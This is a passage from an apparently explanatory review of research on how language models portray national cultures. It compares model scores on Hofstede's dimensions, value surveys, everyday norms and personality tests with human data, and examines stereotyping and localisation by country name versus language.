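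| Score (a high value means) | People, US | People, Japan | GPT-5, no country | GPT-5 as Japanese | DeepSeek V3.1, no country | DeepSeek V3.1 as Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power distance (accepting unequal power) | 40 | 54 | 14 | 84 | 40 | 47 |
| Individualism (self before group) | 91 | 46 | 78 | −4 | 104 | 49 |
| Masculinity (achievement before good relations) | 62 | 95 | 68 | 22 | 43 | 70 |
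| Uncertainty avoidance (preferring clear rules) | 46 | 92 | 30 | 81 | 44 | 85 |
| Long-term orientation (thrift and perseverance) | 26 | 88 | 37 | 52 | 39 | 56 |
| Indulgence (freedom to enjoy life) | 68 | 42 | 84 | −11 | 73 | 17 |
| **Distance from the US** | 0 | 227 | 87 | 318 | 52 | 178 |
| **Distance from Japan** | 227 | 0 | 255 | 253 | 252 | 98 |

Telling GPT-5 to be Japanese increased its distance from the United States from 87 to 318 points but hardly changed its distance from Japan. It moved 76 points closer to Japan on power distance, uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation, and 74 points further away on the other three scores.

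GPT-5 exaggerated a familiar stereotype on power distance, individualism and indulgence, where its scores moved in the right direction but too far. Japan is in the middle of Hofstede's scale on all three, while the Japanese person GPT-5 portrayed is extremely deferential, has almost no individualism and takes no pleasure in life. On masculinity, GPT-5's score moved in the wrong direction, from 68 down to 22, although Japan scores 95.

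A model can move far from the United States on the six scores without getting close to Japan, because it can move in the wrong direction on some scores or overshoot Japan on others. DeepSeek V3.1 moved in the right direction on all six and overshot only on indulgence, so it ended up much closer to Japan than GPT-5 did, while also staying closer to the United States.

The choice of constants is a weakness of these distances. For each score, Luther and Brown chose the constant that puts 50 halfway between the lowest and highest of their 56 results. One extreme result therefore shifts all the others, and a different selection of models would have given different distances from the real Japan. Hofstede's scores are also an imperfect standard, because the first four go back to surveys of IBM employees around 1970. A model whose scores differ from them isn't necessarily wrong about Japan today.

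Comparing two results from the same model cancels out the constants, and the exaggeration remains. When GPT-5 answers as a Japanese person, it scores 74 points higher on power distance than when it answers as an American, while the real gap is 14. The gap is 92 points instead of 45 on individualism, and 102 instead of 26 on indulgence.

Across all eight models, naming the country reduced the distance in 31 of 48 combinations of model and country, or 65%, a little lower than Tao and colleagues' shares. France had the worst results. Five of the models were further from France when told to be French than when told nothing, and all eight "French" profiles were closer to the United States than to France. Like Finland, France was not easy to imitate even though it is Western.

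### One profile for several Asian countries

GPT-5's Japanese and Chinese profiles are only 66 points apart, while the real countries are 162 apart. The next table makes the same comparison for every pair among the United States and the four Asian countries in the study. It uses only differences between results from the same model, so the constants don't affect it.

| Distance between | People | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
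| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US and Japan | 227 | 381 | 276 |
| US and China | 237 | 332 | 234 |
| US and India | 159 | 278 | 223 |
| US and Iran | 140 | 322 | 271 |
| Japan and China | 162 | 66 | 87 |
| Japan and India | 169 | 139 | 82 |
| Japan and Iran | 170 | 144 | 102 |
| China and India | 90 | 75 | 76 |
| China and Iran | 186 | 133 | 106 |
| India and Iran | 110 | 87 | 109 |

GPT-5 overstates the distance between the United States and each of the four Asian countries, and understates the distance between every pair of Asian countries. It gives the four countries power distance scores between 84 and 101 (the real range is 54 to 80), individualism scores between −4 and 13 (really 20 to 48) and indulgence scores between −12 and 1 (really 24 to 42). Its answers seem to describe a generic un-American society that is hierarchical, collectivist and joyless, with small adjustments for each country.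 DeepSeek V3.1 shows a milder version of the same pattern, although its scores for Japan were fairly close to the real ones.

This supports the idea that models caricature a culture as the opposite of their Western default, since the four countries are alike mainly in being unlike America. The evidence from the other models is less consistent. All eight put Japan and China too close together, between 40 and 111 points apart, but not all exaggerate the distance from the United States. Claude Opus 4's American and Japanese profiles are only 140 points apart, compared with a real distance of 227.

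The between-country ratio can be misleading when it is calculated across all countries. If a model exaggerates the gap between America and Asia but shrinks the gaps within Asia, the two errors can partly cancel, and the ratio could be near 1 despite both.

### How much of the movement is progress

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, distinguished how far an answer moves from how much closer it gets. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, for 13 countries, in a main language of each. One prompt told the model to answer as if it were from the country, which is close to Tao and colleagues' method. Another asked how someone from the country would answer, as Durmus and colleagues did.

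They measured every gap on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions with ordered answers, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", the gap is how far along the scale the answers would have to move, on average, to match the survey. For other questions it is the share of answers that would have to change. They then calculated two quantities:

- shift = gap between the model's new answer and its answer to the English question with no country named
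- progress = gap between the old answer and the survey − gap between the new answer and the survey

| Model | Shift, answering as a person from the country | Progress | Shift, predicting a person's answer | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
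| Qwen3-235B | 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

Progress was small compared with the shift in every case. For GPT-5.4, predicting reduced the average gap from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's figures are less certain because it refused many questions, especially in Arabic. When predicting, it gave usable answers to only 79% of questions.

The low progress looks worse than it is, though. Wedgwood and colleagues seem to have collected one answer per question, judging by the number of results, and they compared each answer with a whole country's distribution. Suppose that 60% of Jordanians say yes to a question and 40% say no. A model that switches from no to yes has a shift of 1, but its gap only falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so its progress is 0.2, the highest a single answer can get on this question. Where people disagree, even the best answer makes little progress, and part of the remaining gap exists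 because one answer can't represent the range of views within a country.

This doesn't explain negative progress, which means the model would have done better by ignoring the country. When Qwen predicted answers for people in Britain, Canada and the United States, its progress was −0.020, −0.030 and −0.012. About 40% of its answers got worse and only about a quarter improved. GPT-5.4 improved slightly for the same countries, by 0.010 to 0.025. Three of the four models had their best result for Jordan when predicting answers, and results were also good for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia.

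Newer models show a contrast similar to the one between Jordan and Finland on Tao and colleagues' map. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a rough but useful outline of countries that differ from the English-speaking world in several well-known ways. Answering as Britain requires smaller and more selective corrections, and the models change too much or change the wrong answers.

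The topics fit this explanation, since most of the progress came from questions about well-known contrasts, such as the importance of God. GPT-5.4 put Egypt, Jordan and Morocco well above the world average for religiosity and China, Canada and Britain well below it, matching the surveys. It was much worse at predicting trust in institutions. It predicted far more trust among Indians than they reported, and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

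These results also limit what one can conclude from GPT-5's four similar Asian profiles. GPT-5.4 clearly distinguishes China from Jordan on religion, a subject that Hofstede's six scores don't cover. It places both countries correctly because this difference is part of their popular images. When a popular image is accurate, a stereotype brings a model's answers closer to the survey, so a close match can't show whether the model has any more information about the country.

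A model's answers can also get closer to those of real respondents while varying less from one persona to another. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) had six small open models answer 31 questions from the World Values Survey as personas from 14 countries. Each persona had a region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. On a scale from 0 for identical answers to 100, real people from different countries differed by 37.9 on average, while the models' personas differed by 17.5 to 31.2. This measure combines differences between countries with differences between individuals, so it doesn't show which kind the models reduced.

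Zhang and colleagues then trained the models further on real people's survey answers. Every model's answers moved closer to those of the people it was imitating, but the difference between personas from different countries fell below 11. The trained models had learned to give the most common answer, and they chose it more often than people do. People choose it about half the time, so a model can raise its similarity score by giving that answer for every persona. The most extreme case was a version of Google's Gemma-2 trained without American or Australian respondents. Its similarity score rose by about 2 points, while the difference between its personas fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so its Nigerian and New Zealand personas gave almost the same answers.

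## Whether models overstate or understate national differences

When GPT-5 answered Hofstede's survey as a Japanese person, it made Japan look far more deferential and joyless than it is. But the retrained Gemma-2 gave almost the same answers for Nigerians and New Zealanders. Neither study covers enough countries to show which error is more common. Eriksson and colleagues tested four newer models on 90 societies and found that the models understate national differences by about half.

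### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The human data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario places one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing or kissing, in one of 10 situations, such as a party or a public park. Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to imagine that people from a named society had rated a scenario, and to estimate their average rating to two decimal places. They did this five times for each combination of society and scenario, then averaged the estimates.

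| Model | Between-country ratio | Ratio without survey noise | Correlation across countries | Correlation across scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Eriksson and colleagues call the between-country ratio "compression". The survey averages are a little noisy, since half of them rest on 54 ratings or fewer, and this noise makes the real countries look more different than they are, but removing it raises the ratios only slightly. Depending on the model, the ratio was below 1 in 83% to 93% of scenarios, meaning that the model understated the differences between countries.

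The correlation across countries shows how well a model identifies which societies find a scenario more acceptable. GPT-5's correlation of 0.27 means that its estimates account for only about 7% of the variation between countries in a typical scenario. The last column measures performance on a much easier task, identifying which of the 150 scenarios people in a given society find more acceptable. The models did this well but exaggerated the differences between scenarios, spreading their ratings 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as people did, so they weren't simply avoiding the ends of the scale. They estimated how acceptable people generally find a scenario much better than how this varies between countries.

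Eriksson and colleagues first found these patterns in GPT-5. In April 2026, before querying the other three models, they preregistered two predictions, publicly recording them and the rule for deciding whether they held. They predicted that the average between-country ratio would be below 1 and that models would rank countries more accurately for behaviours that people regard as vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models, so neither pattern is likely to be a chance result picked out of many.

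The second prediction came from large differences between behaviours. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only at 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in what is vulgar, though they call this provisional because they had only 15 behaviours. For example, a guidebook is more likely to warn visitors about kissing in public than about reading a newspaper. Their suggestion fits what Wedgwood and colleagues found about religion, another well-known contrast between countries.

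### Checks on the result

The survey was conducted in local languages but the main prompts were in English, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the language of each survey. The models' between-country ratios rose from 0.41–0.47 to 0.58–0.82, but much of the added variation did not match the real differences between countries. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, while its slope, the share of the real differences that its estimates reproduced, rose only from 0.33 to 0.45.

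Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful pair because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. For all four models, the slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so the models seem to capture almost nothing of how the two countries' norms differ. However, people in Saudi Arabia weren't asked about kissing, so the comparison leaves out the behaviour on which the models did best.

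Changing the question made little difference. The ratios were between 0.41 and 0.55 with a scale from 0 to 100 or a direct question about how appropriate the behaviour is in the country. The survey's respondents were also unusual, as their average age was 28 and about 70% were students. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students and compared its estimates with students' ratings, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The samples were not nationally representative, which matters more for how countries rank than for how large the differences are. But on belief in God and two other values, the same respondents' national averages agreed fairly well with those from representative surveys (correlations of 0.73 to 0.85).

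### Why this counts against simple overshoot

Eriksson and colleagues calculated a slope for each society, which shows how far a model's estimates depart from the world average for every point by which the society actually does. If models exaggerated national differences when the prompt named a country, the ratio and the slope would be above 1, and the slopes would be highest for societies far from the West. Depending on the model, the average slope was between 0.18 and 0.29 for Western societies, 0.26 and 0.44 for Asian societies, and 0.17 and 0.33 for African and Latin American societies. The models separated Asian countries from the world average somewhat more than the others, but still by less than half the actual difference.

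When no country was named, each model's estimates differed from its estimates for the United States by only 0.11 to 0.20 points on average, though Claude Opus 4.6's were slightly closer to its estimates for Australia.

The models moved away from their American default when the prompt named another country, but they gave many different countries much the same norms. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked each model's 90 national profiles by how close they were to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st, so these shared norms were not simply American. GPT-5's four Asian profiles in Hofstede's survey were also similar to one another, but they were much too far from the American profile.

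A model can compress national differences without treating countries as alike, because a forecaster who knows little about a country makes smaller errors by guessing close to the world average. Average squared error is smallest when the between-country ratio equals the correlation. In a typical scenario, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and a ratio of 0.49, so it understated the real differences but still separated countries more than its knowledge justified. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge, or have it and fail to use it when they produce a number.

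The study does not measure variation within countries, because the models estimated averages rather than answering as individuals. It also does not show how the same models would answer in character. GPT-5 exaggerated Japan's differences from America when the prompt told it to be an average Japanese person, but understated differences when it estimated ratings as an outside observer.

The topics and answer formats both differ. Hierarchy is a more familiar part of Japan's image than newspaper reading, and Hofstede's questions require a whole number from 1 to 5. If the true averages in two countries are 2.4 and 2.6, a model that gives one fixed whole number per country must either erase the difference or exaggerate it to at least 1 point.

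### Simulated respondents

Models asked to answer as individuals can also understate national differences. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answer 42 questions as real respondents to the European Social Survey. The sample had 685 respondents from each of 30 countries, and the prompt described each person by up to 20 characteristics, such as age, education, income and political views.

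Most of the information about national differences came from the country's name. When the prompt gave Qwen only a respondent's gender, age and year of birth, its country averages correlated at −0.03 with the real ones on the median question. Adding the country raised the correlation to 0.52, but the between-country ratio was only 0.22, and 0.28 with the full description. These ratios are even lower than those for everyday norms, but the models are much smaller and the countries are all in or near Europe. Abels and colleagues likewise found that models told to answer for a country fell short of its position on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

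The full descriptions hardly helped Qwen tell one person from another within a country. Its answers had a correlation of about 0.03 with those of individual respondents, while a simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21. Qwen's answers showed about 60% of the real within-country spread, but when Wang ran the same prompts twice, 95% of this variation was random. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found a similar loss in larger models. On the World Values Survey, GPT-4o kept 58% of the spread within countries and Claude Opus 4 kept 60%.

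In some of Wang's results that looked like badly mistaken stereotypes, Qwen apparently associated the right attitudes with the countries but misread the answer scale. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, and did worst on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with a correlation of −0.82. Ten of the 11 questions had scales that run against the direction of the question, so that, for example, a low number means strong agreement, and the prompt gave only the range of numbers. When Wang described both ends of the scale in words, adding the country's name helped on most of these questions instead of hurting. Ranking countries in the wrong order on a survey question is therefore weak evidence of a false stereotype unless the prompt explains what the numbers mean.

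Wang also compared Qwen with a method that predicts a country's average from its regional neighbours' averages, without a language model. This method ranked the countries slightly better (a median correlation of 0.55, against 0.44 for Qwen with the full descriptions), and its typical error was less than a third of Qwen's. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the neighbours' averages come from the same survey. But a researcher who has such data for nearby countries would gain little from simulating the missing country.

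### How a smaller gap can look like a caricature

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) concludes the opposite, that models make group membership matter too much, and calls the resulting simulated population a caricature. The study measures how much of the variation in people's answers their group accounts for. In an American survey, political views account for about 1.5% of the real variation in confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's simulated answers. Across countries in the World Values Survey, two Claude models and the larger of the Llama models overstated the importance of country in nearly all 32 combinations tested.

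Like Chae and colleagues' caricature score, this share also depends on the spread within countries, so it can rise even when the gap between them shrinks. For two equally large groups with the same standard deviation, it is:

- share explained by country = (gap ÷ 2)² ÷ ((gap ÷ 2)² + standard deviation²)

In the first section's invented example, the two countries' averages were 2 points apart and the standard deviation within each was 2.4, so country explained 1 ÷ 6.76, or 15%, of the variation. Suppose a model halves the gap to 1 point and cuts the standard deviation to a fifth, 0.48. Country then explains 0.25 ÷ 0.48, or 52%, of the variation. The countries' averages are closer, but nationality is a much better predictor of a simulated person's answer. Country explains more of the variation whenever a model shrinks the spread within countries proportionally more than the spread between them.

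So the findings of *When Synthetic Users Fail* and the study of everyday norms can both be correct. Simulated people may be too easy to sort by country because those from the same country vary too little, even if the differences between countries are not exaggerated. This is still a kind of caricature, since it suggests that people of the same nationality all think alike.

*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak, 2025) shows both overstated and understated national differences in the same data. In August 2023, the researchers had GPT-4 fill in a ten-question personality test 1,000 times as an adult from the United States and 1,000 times as one from South Korea. The simulated Americans took it in English and the simulated Koreans in Korean, as in the human studies used for comparison. The researchers used the most random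 setting to vary the answers as much as possible. In this table, each gap is the American average minus the Korean average, with scores ranging from 2 to 14.

| Trait | People, gap in points | GPT-4, gap in points | People, gap in standard deviations | GPT-4, gap in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
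| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 understated four of the five differences when they are measured in points, but overstated four of them when they are measured in standard deviations, because its simulated people varied only 28% to 58% as much as real people. A reader who saw only the last two columns would conclude that GPT-4 exaggerates national differences in personality.

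### When the model always sides with the majority

Models sometimes exaggerate national differences. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, found both exaggeration and understatement in the same four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked personas of ten nationalities whether their opinion of the United States was favourable, then asked an American persona about ten other countries. Each persona answered each question 100 times, and the researchers compared the results with Pew and Gallup polls.

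In the polls, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States ranged from 44% in Hungary to 93% in Poland. Averaged over the four models, the share was at least 98% for every persona except the French one, at 86%. The spread between the personas' nationalities was about a third of the real spread.

The American persona instead exaggerated the differences between countries, with a spread across the ten countries about one and a half times the real one. Real Americans' favourable opinions ranged from 9% for Russia and North Korea to 88% for Canada, but the persona's were 100% for six countries and below 1% for the other four. Its figure for Mexico was 100%, compared with 59% in the poll, and its figure for Iraq was below 1%, compared with 17%.

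Both errors would occur if a model nearly always gave the majority's answer. Most people in nine of the ten countries liked the United States, so the personas for those nine became almost identical. Most Americans were favourable on some questions and unfavourable on others, so the American persona's opinions moved to the two extremes. Hungary is the only exception. Fewer than half of Hungarians had a favourable view of the United States, but the models still put the share at nearly 100%. Kamruzzaman and Kim think the models also generally tend to be positive when asked directly for an opinion.

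Whether a study finds exaggeration therefore depends partly on its questions. If most people in both countries agree, the difference between the countries will tend to disappear in the model's answers. If narrow majorities in the two countries take opposite sides, a small difference will become a total one. Questions chosen because countries are known to disagree about them will show more exaggeration than questions about eating and talking.

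### A real difference or a national stereotype

GPT-4's simulated Koreans scored lower than its simulated Americans on all five personality traits, which matches the direction of the real differences. Niszczota and colleagues doubt that stereotypes could explain this, because psychologists have often found national stereotypes to be inaccurate.

But the differences all went the same way, so GPT-4 could have got all five right by simply giving Koreans lower scores in general. Much of the match also came from the language of the test rather than the nationality. When the simulated Koreans took the test in English too, the gap in conscientiousness fell from 1.00 to 0.14 points, about a tenth of the real gap, and the gap in emotional stability fell to 0.11. The gap in extraversion, however, rose to 1.14 points, nearly three times the real one. Naming South Korea mostly made the simulated person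 more reserved, which is a familiar stereotype of East Asians. The human studies also used a different language for each country, so part of the real gaps may come from the test or from how people in each country use rating scales.

Psychological research gives fairly little support to stereotypes of national character. The review *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* describes two cases. Canadians' image of themselves is nearly the opposite of Americans' image of themselves, yet when people in each country rated the personality of a compatriot they knew well, the average profiles did not differ. Both Italians and foreigners think of southern Italians as warm and easy-going and of northerners as colder and more organised, but ratings of actual people from the two regions are indistinguishable.

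Wang cites a 2005 study of national character by Terracciano and colleagues, in which raters agreed with each other about what a nation was like, but their ratings did not match the traits that its people reported. Agreement among several language models therefore doesn't prove that they are accurate, because they may all have learned the same popular image.

A better test would use cases where the stereotype does not match the measured difference. Canada and the United States would suit this better than the United States and South Korea, where people do score differently. A model that relies on the stereotype should produce a personality gap between Canadians and Americans, and an accurate model should not. Everyday norms are useful for a similar reason, because there is probably no popular image of how Algerians and Saudis differ about talking or eating in various places. The models' failure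 on these norms suggests that they have little information to use when there is no familiar contrast.

Wang also tested the effect of adding personal details, such as a respondent's income or politics. These should improve a model's answers if it represents how opinions vary within a country, but add little if it has only a general image of the country. Qwen's country averages did not get consistently more accurate with more detail, and information about education, work and income made them less accurate. Wang concludes that the country's name triggers an assumption about the whole country that facts about the respondent don't change. This is good evidence about two small models, but it may not hold for larger ones.

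Real differences are harder to establish for emotions. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) gave four models personas from 110 countries and asked which emotion they would mainly feel in each of 7,665 situations. The largest model was probably GPT-4o-mini. The situations came from a survey in which people in 16 countries described events that had made them feel joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. Every persona got the same situations, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the nationality. The models named shame more often for personas from Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy more often for African personas.

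The survey can't show whether this exaggerates a real difference, because it contains almost the same number of events for each emotion (about 1,095) and so doesn't measure whether people in one region feel shame more often than people in another. Most of the differences between regions were statistically significant, but with more than 800,000 answers for each model and prompt, even very small differences would be.

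Kamruzzaman and colleagues also checked how often a persona named the emotion that a real person from the same country had reported. For events that people had described as shameful, the models were right 20% of the time for the United States, 34% for China and 65% for Malawi. A model that answers "shame" more often for one nationality, with or without good reason, will get more of that nationality's shameful events right, so these scores don't show that the models understand Malawians best.

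The models' explanations are clearer evidence of stereotyping. One situation was a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house. As a Chinese person, Llama 3.2 chose shame and cited Confucian values of family unity. As an Indian, it chose frustration and said that such discussions would be common because of cultural and family expectations. As an American, it chose anxiety because the argument might escalate and harm the relationship. The model used culture to explain the feelings of only the Chinese and Indian personas. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that models are more likely to call an Algerian's dinner "traditional" than an American's.

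*National character stereotypes mirror language use* compared Canadian and American tweets and found that the stereotype of each nation resembles the way its members write. If so, a model could learn the stereotype of Canadians from Canadians' own words, not just from what outsiders write about them, even though Canadians and Americans have much the same personalities.

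## Naming the country compared with using its language

Most of the prompts described so far named a country, but users of language models seldom do. Someone in Istanbul who wants a bedtime story will probably ask for one in Turkish. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, compared the two ways of asking. Pumpkins are mostly green in Japan, for example, but when they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". It answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan.

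In *explicit localisation*, a model adapts to a culture because the prompt names it, whereas in *implicit localisation* the only cue is that the prompt is in the culture's language. If naming the country causes stereotyping, implicit localisation might avoid it.

### Four ways to ask a question

Veselovsky and colleagues varied the language and the mention of a country separately. For Turkey, the four combinations were:

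| | No country named | Country named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | The question in English | "I live in Turkey", then the question |
| Turkish | The question in Turkish (implicit localisation) | The same two sentences in Turkish |

Both versions in the last column test explicit localisation. The other countries were Russia, France, Bangladesh (in Bengali) and the United States, where the local language is English.

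Each question had two possible answers, usually one American and one from the country in question. There were four sets of questions. In the first two, the model had to guess the user's name (Sergey or Bill) or city (Chicago or Istanbul). The researchers generated the third with OpenAI's o1-preview, covering food, drink, traditions and laws, and took the fourth from an existing test, CulturalBench, with the country names removed. They put the options in both orders and averaged the results. They tested GPT-4o, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Aya 8B, a model designed to be multilingual.

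They then calculated:

- explicit–implicit gap = P(local answer, given "I live in X" and the question in English) − P(local answer, given the question in X's language)

The probability that a model gave the local answer usually differed by more than 10 percentage points between prompts that named the country and prompts that used its language. The gap reached 68 points for Aya in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in the 27B version, and from 37 in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in the 70B version.

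The formula changes the language and the mention of a country at the same time, so a model that reads Bengali badly would also have a large gap. Poor comprehension is probably not the main explanation, because the models localised most consistently when the prompt was in the local language and also named the country. GPT-4o's gap is also complicated by refusals. Without a country in the prompt, it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Declining seems reasonable when a stranger asks which city they live in.

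A test with two options is also easy, since a model can get the right answer by avoiding the American one. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B a harder version with five options, one from each culture, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the prompt named the country, the model chose the right option 84% to 91% of the time. With the language alone, it did so 42% of the time in Bengali, about 29% in Russian and Turkish, and 23% in French. So Gemma 2 9B has learned which answers belong to France, but when the question is in French and doesn't name the country, it chooses them barely more often than chance.

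A single word that hints at a country can narrow the gap nearly as much as naming the country. When the researchers put a local dish, city, currency or object before the question, the gap shrank greatly for all models and languages. The words were mostly stock symbols, such as "baguette" and "guillotine" for France and "borscht" and "matryoshka" for Russia.

The American results give mixed support to the idea of a Western default. Gemma 2 9B gave the American answer about 60% of the time when asked in English with no country named, compared with 90% when the prompt named the United States. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because people all over the world use English. In the study of everyday norms, by contrast, models gave almost the same ratings with no country named as they did for the United States.

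### Language and country in a value survey

The questions about names and cities have fairly clear answers, but questions about values don't. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used a similar design with Hofstede's survey. They gave it to four OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models in English and Chinese, naming China, the United States or no country. The table shows the average distance between a model's six scores and the published scores for each country. The two countries' published scores are 237 points apart.

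| Prompt | Distance from China | Distance from the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, no country named | 225 | 109 |
| English, country named | 158 | 114 |
| Chinese, no country named | 191 | 145 |
| Chinese, country named | 177 | 143 |

Naming China in an English prompt reduced the distance from China by 30%, compared with 15% for switching to Chinese and 22% for doing both. Even the lowest average distance, 158, is well above the 90 points that Luther and Brown count as strong alignment.

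The averages don't show how widely the models differed. GPT-4.1 came closest to China, at 89 points, when the prompt was in Chinese and named no country. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six versions of the prompt. Small differences between these distances mean little because they depend on the choice of constants.

Writing in the local language therefore brings out local values less reliably than naming the country. It changes the answers enough that some researchers use several languages to get more variety. But the change isn't always in the right direction, as Eriksson and colleagues' local-language results for everyday norms showed.

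Veselovsky and colleagues argue that researchers should test models both ways, because a prompt that names the country measures what a model can do, while a prompt in the local language is closer to how people use it. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that eight models matched a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly, but favoured men when they generated media content. The shift towards men was largest in Hindi, and also appeared in nearly all the models in Yoruba and Swahili. Tests that named the country in English understated this shift, so on their own they would have made the models look better than they are for people writing in their own languages.

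### The cost in variety

To see how naming the country affects longer answers, Veselovsky and colleagues wrote 24 prompts for stories and other short texts, including a story about a boy and his kite, a diary entry by a dragon, a recipe for a local dish and an explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old. Five models answered each prompt 30 times in each of the five languages, with and without "I live in X". This comparison keeps the language the same, unlike the gap formula.

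The researchers measured homogeneity as the cosine similarity between the texts' embeddings. The next table gives the overall averages, then the rises for the four non-English languages and for English. The rises were calculated from the separate figures in the appendix.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Average rise, other four countries | Rise, United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
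| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.011 | −0.004 |

The overall averages have standard errors of 0.006 to 0.008. For the four open models, the rise is at least three times as large as these errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4o's rise of 0.007 is barely larger than the standard error of either of its averages, 0.006, and could easily be chance, so the strongest model in the test may have lost no variety.

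It is unclear what a rise of 0.03 would mean to a reader. The averages also seem low for 30 answers to the same prompt, so they may include comparisons between answers to different prompts. In that case, a recipe and a bedtime story that both mentioned Turkey would raise the score, even if the 30 bedtime stories were no more alike than before. The comparison also has no human baseline. If people in Ankara wrote 30 stories each for readers who had just said where they live, their stories might become more similar too.

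The paper's main text and appendix give contradictory figures for Gemma 2 9B and the United States. In the main text, naming the United States raises the similarity from 0.285 to 0.339, more than naming any other country. In the appendix, the similarity rises only from 0.286 to 0.297, less than for any other country. The model's other figures are almost the same in both places. The appendix figures are more plausible, because naming the United States made almost no difference to the other four models.

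The disagreement between the main text and the appendix affects whether models could be losing variety because their answers become more foreign. If the main text is right, naming the United States reduces the variety of Gemma's writing at least as much as naming Bangladesh does, so foreignness can't be the cause. If the appendix is right, variety falls mostly when other countries are named, perhaps because English texts already lean towards the United States and naming it adds little. But only the American prompts were in English, so the difference could also come from the language.

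### The cost in stereotypes

Veselovsky and colleagues had GPT-4o, rather than people, compare pairs of texts and choose the one that relied more on clichés about the culture, or declare a tie. For Gemma 2 9B, texts written with the country named scored 13% for Bangladesh, 16% for Russia, 19% for France, 22% for Turkey and 40% for the United States. These scores seem to be the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o found such a text more stereotyped. Texts written without a country's name scored about 1% or less.

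The near absence of stereotypes in the texts with no country named is less impressive given that an explanation of photosynthesis that doesn't mention Turkey can't contain a cliché about Turkey. Naming the country also raised GPT-4o's score for how faithful the texts were to the culture, meaning accurate, nuanced and respectful, from 3–12% to 15–27%. A text that says more about a country gives the writer more chances both to get it right and to stereotype it.

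The United States, the supposed Western default, got Gemma's highest stereotype score, which fits poorly with the idea that caricature is the opposite of that default. The recipes show how this can happen. Asked in English for a local dish, Gemma gave a recipe for ribollita, which is a Tuscan bread soup and not American. When the user lived in the United States, it offered shrimp and grits and stressed that the dish was "distinctly American, but with a little southern twist". GPT-4o may also be better at spotting American clichés than Bengali ones, since Spliethöver and colleagues found that models are unreliable judges of stereotypes.

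The user's instruction may also be part of the cause. Someone who mentions where they live before asking for a story seems to be hinting that it matters, and a helpful writer would use the information.

### Where the country's name takes effect

Veselovsky and colleagues looked for a way to make Gemma 2 9B localise without naming the country. Gemma processes text through a series of layers. After each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer then changes. The researchers located the layers that matter for culture with a method called activation patching:

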